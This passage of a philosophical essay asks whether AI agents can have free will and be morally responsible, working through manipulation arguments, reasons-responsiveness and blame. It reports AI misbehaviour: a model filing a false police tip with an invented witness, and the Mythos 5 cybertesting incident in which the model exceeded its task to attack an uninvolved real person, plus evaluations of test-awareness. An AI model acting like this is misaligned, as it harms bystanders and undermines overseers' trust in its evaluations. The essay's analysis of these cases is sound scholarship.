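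The toy taxi's second weakness is that the openness disappears when an engineer replaces "battery low" with "battery below 14.4 percent". List accepts only the description that belongs to the best explanation of the agent's behavior, and here the engineer's is clearly better. He concedes that a truly deterministic psychology would threaten human free will in a way that deterministic physics does not. He thinks such a psychology unlikely, since genes, upbringing and education account for only part of the differences in how people behave. For a simple machine, however, engineers have already written the equivalent.

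The next step of an agent built on a language model may depend on the random seed, or on the last digits of two nearly tied scores. No description of the agent's goals and beliefs will include these details, so such a description leaves more than one next step open, as List's account requires. But in such cases the seed or the digits determine which step the agent takes, and neither has anything to do with its reasons.

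### Options inside the program

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, looked for alternatives in the agent's own calculations. McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, divides a decision into two stages. In the first, the system lists actions it could take and works out what each would lead to. In the second, it picks the action whose result it prefers. With two actions, a₁ and a₂, in a situation s, the rule is:

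Choose(a₁, a₂, s) = a₁ if the agent prefers Result(a₁, s) to Result(a₂, s), and otherwise a₂

His example is "greedy John", who always prefers more money. One action would leave John with $2 million and another with $1 million. The first stage allows both, so it does not settle by itself what John will do. The second stage adds his preference, which determines that he takes the $2 million. The whole process is deterministic, but one part of it treats more than one action as possible, and the process could not work without that part.

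A planning program therefore needs the concept of "can". A chess program cannot limit its list to the move it will make, because it determines that move by comparing the moves on the list. McCarthy had already written in a 1984 letter, *Free will and determinism*, that a robot clearly needs to apply the word "can" to itself. The results on the list are only rough descriptions, because no robot could compute the full state of the world after each action.

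An incompatibilist can respond that the list reflects only the program's ignorance of its own decision. McCarthy does not argue the point at length, but writes that readers whose philosophy rules out calling this free will may call it imitation free will.

Investigators can apply McCarthy's sense of "could" by checking which options the taxi's software generated. The planning software of a self-driving car may generate several possible paths and score each one. If the records show that braking was among them and received a low score, the taxi could have braked in McCarthy's sense, and the investigators should examine how the software scores paths. If braking was never among them, perhaps because the cameras did not register the pedestrian, the taxi did not have that option in his sense, even though its brakes worked.

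This kind of free will depends on what happens inside the system, and outward behavior may not reveal it. A typical tic-tac-toe program compares moves, but another program could make exactly the same moves by looking up each position in a table. McCarthy denies that the second program has free will. He thinks people's reflexes and well-practiced skills don't involve it either, and that a frog flicking out its tongue at a fly probably doesn't compare options.

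He proposed an experiment to find out whether apes compare consequences. An ape pulls a lever left or right, and a prize then bounces off six baffles and goes to either that ape or a rival. The experimenter sets each baffle one of two ways, so there are 64 arrangements. If an ape that has practiced on 32 of them can handle the other 32 without trial and error, it is probably following the prize's path in its mind. A similar test would suit a language-model agent, because a familiar task might have been in its training data and the agent might respond without comparing consequences. For example, the refund agent's four probabilities don't show that it has worked out how each action would affect the customer.

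### Doing without alternatives

In a 1969 article, Harry Frankfurt disputed the premise that nothing deserves blame unless it could have done something else. He imagined a man named Black who wants Jones to perform a certain act, and who will force him only if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never steps in. Jones could not have avoided the act, because Black would have forced him. Yet Black played no part in what happened, so it is hard to see why his presence should excuse Jones.

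The same structure can occur in a taxi. Suppose a second computer would release the taxi's brakes if the first one ever applied them at this crosswalk. On the day of the crash, the first computer never applies them. The taxi could not have stopped, but the second computer plays no part in its failure to stop, so an investigator would look for the cause in the first.

A well-known difficulty with Frankfurt's case is that Black must know what Jones is about to decide. If some earlier sign guarantees Jones's decision, an incompatibilist will say that Jones was never free and that the example assumes what it should prove. If the sign is unreliable, Jones may still decide otherwise before Black can act. List suggests another reply, which separates the agent's internal state from its surroundings. Black restricts Jones from outside, which leaves open whether Jones's own capacities allowed another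 decision.

Dennett used Martin Luther to make a point like Frankfurt's. When the church demanded that he take back his criticism, Luther reportedly answered, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Most people treat his refusal as a free act. List thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do.

If Frankfurt is right, blame could still be possible even if the consequence argument is sound. Cyr and Gilley call philosophers who take this position source compatibilists, because they care about where an act came from rather than what else could have happened. On this view, the taxi isn't excused just because it couldn't have done otherwise, but it doesn't follow that it deserves blame. The act would still have to come from the taxi in the right way, which is less clear when other people chose its goals.

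### Language models, chess computers and thermostats

Frank Martela, a researcher at Aalto University in Finland, believes that some AI agents already qualify. His *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025) discusses agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and a way of carrying out plans. Such an agent can set itself goals, break them into steps and adjust its tactics as results come in. According to ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, Martela applies List's three conditions to two examples: Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and a fictional killer drone with the abilities of present-day unmanned aircraft. He concludes that both have free will, at least of a "functional" kind.

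The fictional drone adds little evidence because its author can give it any abilities. Voyager is a better case because anyone can check whether explaining its behavior by its goals works better than the alternatives. List agrees with much of this but is more cautious, offering a way to decide whether a system has free will without claiming that any current system does. He also dislikes the label "functional free will" because it may suggest a lesser version of some real, physical free will, which he thinks doesn't exist.

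Whether language models have beliefs is still in dispute. Critics have called them "stochastic parrots" that produce statistically fitting text without believing anything. A model may also give different users inconsistent answers. List cites the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who reply that accurate internal beliefs might be very useful for predicting text, so the question is largely empirical. He also cites a study in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found individual neurons in language models that reliably track places and dates.

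Engineers can also test causal control by rerunning an agent with one thing changed. In the Philadelphia case, they could give Claude Haiku 4.5 a different goal while keeping the webpage the same, then restore the original goal and vary details that should not matter to it. If the false tip disappears when the goal changes but persists through the other changes, the goal made the difference. If the model invents a witness regardless of its instructions, or only with certain seeds, its goal does not explain the behavior.

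List argues that we should ascribe free will to a system only when treating it as an agent that makes choices explains its behavior clearly better than other descriptions do. He therefore ascribes it to neither a chess computer nor a thermostat, though both may seem to meet his conditions. The chess computer considers the legal moves and chooses the one that scores best, and the thermostat turns on the heat when it "believes" that the room is colder than it "wants". But we can explain their behavior at least as well by describing the chess computer as a rule that assigns one next position to every position on the board, and the thermostat as a switch that closes below a certain temperature.

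This works for the thermostat but is less convincing for the chess computer, because nobody can write out the complete rule from positions to moves. In practice, we state the rule by saying that the computer picks the move with the highest score, and List admits in a footnote that this brings choice back in. He also says that if a system is so complex that other explanations become infeasible in practice, it may deserve the same treatment as a human being. A strong chess program seems close to that point. McCarthy accepts that chess programs have his simple kind of free will. List allows for degrees of free will, so a chess program may have a very narrow kind, limited to chess moves. Either way, the taxi is a more serious candidate for free will than the thermostat.

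### Predictability and luck

Some researchers think a machine has free will only if it is unpredictable. List cites as examples Alžběta Krausová and Hananel Hazan, who wrote about creating free will in AI in 2013, and M. Hadley, who published "The Free Will Algorithm" in 2025. The view has some plausibility, because people call a machine mechanical when they can see exactly what it will do next, and free will is supposed to be the opposite.

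List uses his own habits to argue that a predictable choice can still be free. He dislikes alcohol, so friends who know this can predict that he will order something else in a restaurant, but he still makes a choice every time. If predictability took away freedom, the people with the clearest and steadiest reasons would be the least free. An agent would also lose its free will when a faster computer made it predictable, even though nothing in the agent had changed.

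Real randomness doesn't make an agent more responsible either. Van Inwagen called this objection the *Mind* argument, after the journal that often printed it. In the version that Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* (2012) quotes, an act that occurs by chance is not under the agent's control, so the agent does not perform it freely. Suppose a taxi with a quantum device approaches the crosswalk 1,000 times in exactly the same state, and brakes 700 times. Its weights, goals and camera images were the same every time, so nothing about the taxi explains why it braked on one run and not on another. If it hits the pedestrian, that is bad luck, and it is hard to see how bad luck could make it more deserving of blame than a taxi that was always going to hit him.

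The objection also applies to List's view, on which an agent's acts are undetermined when we describe it as an agent. If "passenger waiting, battery low" is compatible with both acts, then whichever one occurs seems a fluke from the agent's point of view. List responds by distinguishing what an agent can do from what it has reason to do. Luther could have recanted, but only standing firm fitted his convictions. So his past as an agent did not determine his act, but the act was not a fluke.

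This answer works well for Luther, who had overwhelming reasons on one side. It helps less when the reasons are nearly balanced, or when an agent does something it has little reason to do. In the refund example, a high temperature makes the agent deny about 8 percent of requests, even though denial gets the lowest score. The agent's reasons don't explain why a particular customer is among the 8 percent. By List's own distinction, the agent can make such a denial without endorsing it.

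### The same excuse for people

The legal theorist Jaap Hage applies the no-choice argument to human beings. He considers a driver who has an accident while her children are quarreling in the back seat. If we hold every fact fixed, including the quarrel and the state of her brain, either only one outcome could follow or the outcome was arbitrary. Hage thinks she doesn't deserve blame in either case. Lawyers avoid this result by considering her general ability to drive and ignoring facts such as the quarrel, so they conclude that she could have been more careful. Hage objects that this capacity can't justify holding her responsible, because choosing which facts to ignore was already part of the decision to hold her responsible.

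He concludes that neither people nor machines ever deserve to be liable, and that if we make either liable, it should be for the good it does. Compatibilists need not accept this conclusion. An engineer who says that a bridge can carry 40 tons also leaves out many facts, including that it is now carrying only a bicycle. She chooses which facts to set aside, but she still has to find out whether the bridge would hold 40 tons. What a driver can do, given her skills and eyesight, may be just as much a matter of fact.

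Hage's comparison shows that determinism alone doesn't justify treating the taxi differently from the driver. Someone who excuses the taxi only because its state fixed its act must also excuse the driver if her state fixed her act. An incompatibilist can deny that the driver's state fixed her act, but then has to explain why an undetermined choice is more than luck.

A difference between them has to come from something else, and it may come from the capacity to think in moral terms. List holds that moral responsibility requires both this capacity and free will. He suggests that great apes plausibly have all three of the capacities that make up free will but largely lack the capacity for moral thought. A chimpanzee that snatches another's food may have been able to leave it alone and still not be a fit target for blame, and the same could be true of a taxi that was able to brake.

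## Agents designed and trained by others

Suppose engineers built a taxi that could have braked and could think in moral terms. Someone might still excuse it for the collision because other people gave it its character. The taxi acted on its own goals, but a company had picked them. This excuse concerns where an agent's character came from, so it could apply even to an agent that could have acted otherwise. Philosophers have developed it through stories about manipulated human beings.

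### Professor Plum's four cases

The philosopher Derk Pereboom argues that nobody deserves blame for an act if factors beyond their control determined it. He means blame that someone deserves simply for knowingly doing wrong, whether or not blaming them does any good. *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* lays out his four-case argument, in which Professor Plum always murders someone called White for personal advantage. Only the cause of his decision changes:

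1. Neuroscientists can control Plum's brain by radio. Just before he starts thinking, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly selfish, which inevitably leads him to decide to kill.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, so that he would make this decision in these circumstances.
3. Plum's community trained him to reason in this way before he was able to resist.
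4. Plum had a normal upbringing in a deterministic universe, and he ended up reasoning in the same way.

In all four cases, Plum meets the conditions that leading compatibilists propose for responsibility. The murder is in character, since he is often selfish. His desire to kill is not irresistible, and he wants to act on it. He would have decided against the murder if he had expected worse consequences for himself. He can also regulate his behavior by moral reasons, and typically does when his selfish reasons are weak.

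Pereboom expects readers to excuse Plum when neuroscientists control him by pressing a button. He thinks it would then be arbitrary to blame Plum just because the neuroscientists did their work forty years earlier, or because a community did it instead. Nobody manipulates Plum in the last case, but Pereboom argues that this doesn't matter, because we would still excuse Plum if the manipulation came from a machine that had formed by chance. If no step from one case to the next makes a relevant difference, Plum is not responsible in the ordinary deterministic case either.

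### Ernie and the trained agent

Alfred Mele's zygote argument involves no interference with an existing person. As De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, tell the story, a goddess named Diana wants a certain event to occur in thirty years. She knows the exact state of her deterministic universe and its laws. She therefore creates a zygote, a fertilized egg, that she knows will grow into a man named Ernie, who will bring the event about. The adult Ernie is mentally healthy and deliberates reliably, according to Mele's description, which Fischer, in *Zygote Argument Remixed*, quotes. The argument runs:

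1. Because of the way Diana produced his zygote, Ernie is not free or morally responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility go, his origin does not differ significantly from that of any normal person in a deterministic universe.
3. So determinism rules out freedom and moral responsibility.

*The Zygote Argument is invalid* (2015) recounts how Mele later weakened the argument's conclusion. The premises imply that normal people in a deterministic universe aren't free or responsible, but not that determinism is the reason.

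A trained AI agent comes close to being a real Ernie. Before the agent performs its first task for a user, its developer can choose the training data and the behavior that training rewards, test the result, and discard a version it doesn't like.

Unlike Diana, the taxi's developer neither wanted the collision nor knew that it would happen. This greatly affects how much blame the developer deserves, but perhaps not how much the taxi deserves. De Marco and Cyr discuss Natalie, a sweet-natured woman who acquires a killer's values overnight because of a strange electromagnetic storm. Anyone who excuses Natalie for the murder she then commits must have some reason other than that somebody planned it.

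By stipulation, Ernie also has every ability that compatibilists require for responsibility. Today's agents may lack some of these abilities, in which case a compatibilist can excuse them without considering who made them. Their origin starts to matter if engineers supply the missing abilities.

### Accepting that a designed agent can be responsible

Some compatibilists accept that Plum and Ernie are responsible, a response that the philosopher Michael McKenna calls the hard-line reply. Harry Frankfurt took this position, writing that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire that fits with the rest of his mind, "it really does not matter how he got that way". On this view, a company could build a responsible agent by giving it a coherent set of desires that it endorses. Its defenders must also accept that Plum is fully responsible even when the neuroscientists press their button seconds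 before he decides.

McKenna tries to reduce this difficulty by taking Pereboom's cases in reverse order. He argues that an open-minded person should start unsure whether Plum is responsible in the ordinary deterministic case. If the cases don't differ in any relevant way, she should be equally unsure about the button case. Pereboom replies that an open-minded person also lets new examples change her mind, and that the button case is such an example. This seems right, but it will persuade only those who find the example clear.

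Other hard-liners accept that a manipulated agent is responsible but limit what it is responsible for. They might blame a taxi for failing to brake, but not for being the kind of taxi that puts punctuality before caution. Some also hold that manipulation makes the agent less blameworthy.

An agent could have an excuse based on how its makers shaped it even if a quantum device replaced its random number generator. De Marco and Cyr describe Paru, a gentle woman whom manipulators give a killer's values. Her universe is not deterministic, and until the last moment she may kill one neighbor, kill his twin or fall unconscious. If she isn't responsible for the murder, something other than determinism must excuse her. De Marco and Cyr add, however, that it is hard to construct an equally convincing case about someone designed from the very beginning, the kind of case most like that of a trained agent.

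### What history would a model need?

Other compatibilists reply that responsibility depends partly on how an agent came to have its values. Mele supports this with the story of Sweet Sally, one of the kindest people on Earth. While she sleeps, psychologists erase her values and implant those of Chuck, a murderer who had deliberately trained himself to be wholeheartedly cruel. The next day, she kills a neighbor. Sally and Chuck now have similar values, but many people would blame Chuck, and not Sally, for killing someone.

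Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility: Agents' Histories and Little Agents*, draws a condition from such cases. Roughly, an agent is not responsible for an act if all of the following are true:

- For years, its values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
- It was responsible for having those values.
- Manipulators recently replaced them without its consent.
- Nothing remains of the old values that could help it refuse.

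This excuses Sally, but it would not excuse a newly trained model, which had no such values for anyone to replace. It might excuse an agent that a hacker retrained overnight, but only if the agent had been responsible for its earlier values.

Mele imagines agents with no past, called "minutelings". They are cloned human bodies that remain unconscious for years, then receive the complete psychology of a normal adult and live for at most a minute. He says he is agnostic about whether a minuteling is responsible for its decision. A new copy of an AI agent, started for a single task, is in a similar position.

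John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza also require an agent to make the process behind its acts its own by "taking responsibility" for it. To do this, the agent must see that its choices have effects in the world and regard itself as a fair target of reactive attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. It must also base these beliefs appropriately on its evidence. A child might form them after she breaks a toy and sees a playmate cry over it and get angry with her.

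A language model can easily write that it takes responsibility, because it has learned from human texts full of such statements. Writing this wouldn't meet the requirement about evidence. An agent that remembered its acts, saw how people responded and revised its view of itself would be a better candidate. Reinforcement learning, which makes acts more likely if they score highly in training, is a little like a child's experience. But the developer decides what scores highly, and the scores can change the agent's behavior without giving it any beliefs about itself.

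Mele doubts that these beliefs need such a history. He imagines Phil, a generous man who believes, for philosophical reasons, that nobody is a fair target of praise or blame. Surgeons implant the opposite belief overnight, and the next morning Phil helps build a house for charity, as he often does. Most people would probably still give him credit. By the same reasoning, a model's view of itself might count even if its developer trained it in. But Phil's generosity has a long history, and a new model has nothing comparable.

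In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) use Mele's earlier work to argue that robots would not be responsible even if they had consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their values, because engineers gave them their basic goals, which the robots apparently can't get rid of. On this argument, learning would not make them responsible either, because a robot needs some goal, such as a score to maximize, before it can learn anything.

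Babies also start with drives they did not choose. Hakli and Mäkelä respond that the kind of process matters, and that engineering is closer to brainwashing than to growing up. But in one of their own examples, a soldier's son adopts his tyrannical father's values, becomes a mercenary, and later rejects those values to become a peace activist. He seems responsible because he could revise the values he was raised with, which suggests a different test that a designed agent might also pass. Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, argues against Hakli and Mäkelä that designed agents can be responsible under all mainstream theories of responsibility.

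Developers usually don't write each of a machine's acts in advance, and Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, thinks this could affect whether the machine is responsible. He compares a machine's design to covert manipulation, which excuses the machine, but allows that a sufficiently weak and high-level design might leave it free enough to be responsible, though he doesn't say how weak. The neuroscientists who programmed Plum at birth didn't write each of his acts in advance either, but they shaped the reasoning that led him to murder.

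Training may have more in common with Plum's upbringing in a selfish community, and people often do blame adults who had such an upbringing. But a community has less control than a developer, because it can't choose everything a child sees or erase the child and start again. So a company having trained its agent doesn't settle whether the agent is responsible, which also depends on how tightly the company controlled the result and whether the agent can still change its goals.

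### How manipulation affects people's judgments

*Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) reports seven online experiments testing which features of manipulation lead people to excuse a manipulated person. Each experiment had 480 participants in the United States. Every participant read one version of one of six stories, then rated statements about the characters from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

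In one story, a tourist at the top of a Manhattan skyscraper wants a man named Cedric dead. He drops a pill into a businessman's coffee, and the drug makes the businessman desperate to kill someone. The businessman deliberately knocks over a table, which kills Cedric. In another version, a pigeon accidentally drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman kills Cedric to avoid a scalding. The last experiment compared the pill with a nut that the tourist dropped on purpose, knowing how the businessman would react. These are the average ratings across the six stories:

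| What made the killer act | Killer's free will | Killer's moral responsibility | Moral responsibility of whoever or whatever started it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: a person altered his mind | 2.64 | 3.55 | 6.35 |
| Experiment 1: a non-human cause, by accident | 5.62 | 5.74 | 2.13 |
| Experiment 7: a person altered his mind | 2.78 | 3.58 | 6.60 |
| Experiment 7: a person altered only his surroundings | 5.23 | 5.48 | 6.01 |

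The other experiments varied smaller details. The killer's rating did not differ significantly between cases where a human had accidentally set him off and cases where a non-human had. The rating fell slightly if the manipulator intended the killer's act or the death. It fell below the midpoint of the scale only when the manipulation bypassed the killer's normal reasoning, as the pill did.

Murray and Lombrozo conclude that ordinary intuitions don't support the manipulation argument. People excuse the businessman because the drug bypassed his reasoning, and determinism alone doesn't bypass anyone's reasoning. This is good evidence about Plum and the button, but weaker evidence about Ernie or a trained agent, because their designers acted before either had any reasoning to bypass.

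### Intellect and will

In their essay on the taxi, Danks and Kirby turn to theologians of the 13th and 14th centuries, such as Thomas Aquinas, who faced the similar problem of how people could be responsible for their actions if an all-knowing God designed them and knew what they would do. The theologians distinguished the intellect, which works out the possible actions, from the will, which chooses among them. On a rainy day, a woman uses her intellect to work out that she should take an umbrella, and her will to pick the red one over the blue one. She isn't responsible for an action if her intellect leaves it as the only possible one, and she is fully responsible if her intellect places no limits on her.

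Danks and Kirby suggest that developers supply an AI system's "intellect" by choosing how it learns and how it can respond. If the developer explicitly specified how a self-driving taxi should behave around crosswalks, its behavior there comes from its intellect, and the developer is responsible. But suppose the crosswalk is painted unusually, or the taxi learned something the developer didn't have in mind. If the taxi then selects an unexpected option, the act comes mainly from its "will", and the taxi is responsible.

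This could reward developers for not thinking ahead. Suppose one company spends a year listing unusual crosswalks and writing a rule for each, while another doesn't. Each company's taxi then hits someone at a crosswalk with faded stripes. The careful company is responsible because it wrote the rule that failed, but the careless one can blame its taxi's will.

Danks and Kirby could reply that their criterion concerns only moral responsibility. They don't claim to know whether the taxi company would be liable, so a court might still make the careless company pay. But the moral verdict would be wrong, because that company chose not to prepare its taxi for unusual crosswalks.

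The taxi's will is also hard to separate from what the developer supplied, since the same weights produce both expected and unexpected acts. An act is unexpected because of the limits of the developer's knowledge, which may have no bearing on whether the taxi is free. The criterion also has odd results for people. It would make Martin Luther, whose convictions left him only one acceptable course, less responsible for defying the church than the woman is for picking the red umbrella.

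### Can both be fully responsible?

Blaming an agent's designer doesn't have to reduce the agent's own blame, though people often talk as if the two had to divide a fixed amount of responsibility. If a woman hires a man to commit a murder, her guilt doesn't halve his. Compensation does have to be divided, because if a hospital bill is $50,000 and the company pays $40,000, only $10,000 remains.

One person can reduce another's responsibility by interfering with their abilities, as the tourist did with his pill. But the businessman would have the same excuse if he had taken the pill by accident and nobody were to blame. Some philosophers suspect that we excuse manipulated people only because we blame the manipulator instead. De Marco and Cyr note that Mele can stipulate that Diana is "stark raving mad", so that she isn't responsible either. Anyone who still excuses Ernie in that case isn't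 doing so because they blame Diana instead.

Participants in Murray and Lombrozo's last experiment also rated both men highly for moral responsibility when the tourist altered only the businessman's surroundings, giving the tourist 6.01 and the businessman 5.48. In other experiments, though, the tourist's rating was lower if the businessman intended the death than if he merely foresaw it. The businessman's intention came later and could not have affected what the tourist did, so it is hard to see why it should make the tourist less responsible.

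So if an AI agent met all the conditions for moral responsibility, it and its developer could both be fully to blame for the same harm. If the taxi isn't to blame, that doesn't make the company more to blame, because the company's blame depends on what it did and what it could have known.

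## Blaming an AI agent

The injured pedestrian may be angry with the taxi itself, no matter who built it. Whether his anger makes sense depends partly on what blame is. *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* (Altehenger and Menges, 2024) starts from a rough definition of blame as a reaction to something wrong with someone or with what they did. Blame can be open anger, resentment that nobody else notices, or a calm decision to end a friendship.

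Blaming an agent, unlike disliking it, involves thinking that it has violated a standard. A person may dislike a taxi's jerky steering or a colleague's laugh without thinking that either violates one. We also use the word "blame" in a different sense, to name a cause, as when a power company blames a storm for an outage. Blame differs from punishment, which imposes a penalty. A widow can silently blame her husband's killer for thirty years, and a city can fine a driver for an expired parking meter without anyone thinking worse of him.

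Engineers sometimes use words of blame to diagnose a problem. After several incidents in which its models acted against real computer systems, Anthropic diagnosed "recklessness", meaning a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Calling a person reckless normally blames him, but an engineer who calls a model reckless may only be describing a tendency that she wants to train away.

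Whether blame is fitting is a separate question from whether it is useful. An attitude is fitting if its object is the way the attitude presents it. A child's fear of a monster in the cellar may usefully keep her away from the wine, but it isn't fitting, because there is no monster. Blame presents its target as responsible for a wrong, so it fits the taxi only if the taxi is morally responsible.

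### Resentment and the objective attitude

In his 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*, the philosopher P. F. Strawson approached responsibility through people's emotions toward each other. If a stranger steps on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but you will resent him only if he did it out of contempt. Strawson called such responses reactive attitudes. They include resentment and gratitude toward people who affect us, indignation on behalf of others, and guilt about our own conduct. All of them depend on how much regard one person shows for another.

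He contrasted them with the objective attitude, which means seeing someone as a thing to manage, train, cure or avoid. A nurse may take this attitude toward a patient in a severe psychosis who hits her. She can fear or pity him, but she doesn't resent the blow or argue with him about whether she deserved it. People can also take this attitude toward ordinary adults for a while, for instance to get through a difficult family dinner.

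Strawson noticed that some excuses apply to a single act and others to the person. "He didn't see you" gives you a reason not to resent what he did, but you could still fittingly resent him for something else. "He's only two" means that resenting the child for anything is unfitting until he grows up. If the taxi's cameras failed to register the pedestrian, that would excuse the act, but the taxi needs such an excuse only if it can be fitting to resent a taxi at all.

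Neither kind of excuse depends on determinism. We excuse a two-year-old because he can't yet take part in adult relationships, not because earlier causes determined what he did. Determinism, even if true, would not put every adult in his position. A follower of Strawson would therefore reject the no-choice argument but might still excuse the taxi as incapable of regard or contempt for the man in the crosswalk.

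Strawson's account is weak on machines because it only describes how people do respond. People already get angry at printers, and if they came to resent driverless taxis sincerely and by habit, a description of their attitudes could not show that they were mistaken. Showing that requires knowing which abilities make something a fitting target of resentment.

### Recognizing reasons and acting on them

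Fischer and Ravizza argue in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control* that agents are responsible for an act only if they take responsibility for the process behind it and that process is reasons-responsive. A reasons-responsive process combines receptivity, the capacity to recognize reasons for acting, with reactivity, the capacity to act on those reasons. A sleepwalker who knocks over a lamp lacks both. Someone with a severe compulsion to wash her hands may be receptive but not reactive, because she recognizes that she should stop but can't.

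Testing whether a process responds to reasons means imagining what it would do if given different ones. A deterministic process can pass this test because it can act differently in different situations, even though it can act only one way in each. So an agent can be reasons-responsive even if it could not have acted otherwise in the exact situation it was in.

Fischer and Ravizza set a higher standard for receptivity than for reactivity. An agent must recognize reasons in a pattern that others can understand, and some of them must be moral reasons. For example, it would be odd to see a ticket price of $1,000 as a reason to stay home but not a price of $2,000. For reactivity, it is enough that the agent would act differently for a good reason in one possible case. They keep this requirement weak so that weak-willed people don't escape blame. If a shoplifter who knows better would have put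 the watch back if she had seen a guard, she has the power to act on reasons but failed to use it.

Unpredictable behavior sometimes suggests that an AI agent isn't responding to reasons. For example, whether it hands over a customer's private address might depend on the random seed, or on a rewording that leaves the meaning unchanged. But an agent can also surprise people because it notices reasons they missed, just as a good doctor's diagnosis can surprise her patient and still follow the evidence closely.

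The taxi responds to some of the right features, braking for people in crosswalks and presumably not for a drifting plastic bag. But its receptivity to reasons is narrow. Suppose a passenger is bleeding badly and begs it to drive to a hospital instead of his office. A human driver would see that this matters more than the booking, but the taxi may have no way to represent it as a reason. It may be receptive only to considerations that its developer or training enabled it to register. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, such narrow receptivity is a much better excuse than determinism.

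### Calling an act harmful and doing it anyway

Agents built on language models can discuss almost any moral reason, which makes them harder to excuse in this way. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested how well Claude Mythos 5 could attack a simulated computer network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the test deliberately gave the model internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst run, it attacked someone who had nothing to do with the test, whom it treated in its reasoning as a simulated character. AISI (2026) reports that the attack did no real harm.

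Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation. They stopped just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real, unrelated person. Then they either let the model carry on or asked it about the situation. With about four additions, it answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and go beyond its task. But when they let it carry on, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. It usually stopped only when they added an explicit instruction not to attack, in 22 of 25 runs.

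The model's answers suggest that it can recognize the moral reason, and its obedience to the instruction shows that it can act on some reasons. Taken at face value, this meets Fischer and Ravizza's weak requirement for reactivity, because they hold that a process able to act on one reason to do otherwise can act on any. Mele has challenged this claim with the example of a man who fears going outdoors so much that he would leave his house only if it were on fire. His ability to leave because of a fire hardly shows that he could leave for his daughter's wedding. Likewise, a model that stops when someone orders it to may be unable to stop for the sake of the person it is about to harm.

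It is also unclear whether the model recognized the reason while it was acting. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the training meant to make Mythos 5 behave well may have carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks. When a man agrees that it is wrong to shout at waiters and then shouts at one, we assume he knew better at the time. In a language model, the ability to give the right answer may be much less closely connected to the process that selects its actions than in a person. If the connection is weak enough, we can learn little from its answers about the process behind the attack, which is the one Fischer and Ravizza would assess.

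*Beyond Personhood* (Dai 2024) makes a related point about language models that answer questions about moral dilemmas. It uses three conditions for responsibility from List and the philosopher Philip Pettit: an agent must face a morally significant choice, be able to judge the options, and have the control needed to choose between them. A model that writes that one action is better than another may have no power to bring about either. Mythos 5 had that power because it was acting through software tools, and it could have left the stranger alone. But it is unclear whether the judgment it gave when asked influenced how it used those tools.

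Later Claude models attacked less often in a separate evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted the last step of an attack on an outsider in 60 percent of runs, compared with 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. The rate rose among OpenAI's models, from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra, although Astra's reasoning usually included a statement that its tool results were fabricated.

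The later Claude models also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment, that is, whether they reliably act as intended. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether these models behave better or just notice tests more often. The difference matters for blame. A driver who slows down near a school only when she sees a police car is responding to a reason, but that reason is the police car and not the children. But people often behave well for this sort of reason, as Gogoshin (2024) points out in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, and we still hold them responsible.

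A rerun of the false tip in Philadelphia could also test whether Claude Haiku 4.5 responds to moral reasons, for instance by telling it that a false lead could send detectives after an innocent man. Bot Mutiny quotes the end of the tip, where the model asked the police to contact it if the information was relevant. A human liar who wrote that would understand that a detective might call, but the model may only have been completing the form the way witnesses usually do.

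### Does blame require feeling?

Suppose an agent passed all these tests but felt nothing. The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues in *Moral zombies*, a 2021 paper, that it would still not be responsible. In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature physically identical to a person but without any experience. Véliz's moral zombies behave like moral agents and feel nothing, and she thinks algorithms are zombies of this kind. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

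1. An agent is morally responsible only if it understands what it does to others.
2. Nobody can understand what it is to inflict pain without having felt pain.
3. Algorithms feel nothing.
4. So algorithms are not morally responsible.

She adds that a being without feelings can't value anything. An algorithm's "values" would be items on a list, each with a number for its importance.

People born unable to feel physical pain, a rare condition, are a possible counterexample to the second premise. A woman with this condition can learn from others that burns hurt, and hardly anyone would excuse her for deliberately burning a child. Véliz could answer that the woman has felt fear and grief, so she understands what it is like for something to be bad. This is a fair reply, but it leaves open what the experience contributes to responsibility. If people need it to know that suffering is a strong reason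 against an act, perhaps a machine could learn this secondhand, as the woman learned that burns hurt. If they need it to care about others, having felt pain is not enough, since some psychopaths have felt plenty of pain and care very little about other people's.

List, who with Pettit defended holding organized groups responsible, sees no barrier in principle to an electronic moral agent. Companies are a helpful comparison because people often blame them, even though a company seems to have no experiences apart from those of its employees and owners. The comparison is limited, however, because a company's directors can be ashamed of what it did and change its policy for that reason, while an AI agent has no members to feel ashamed on its behalf.

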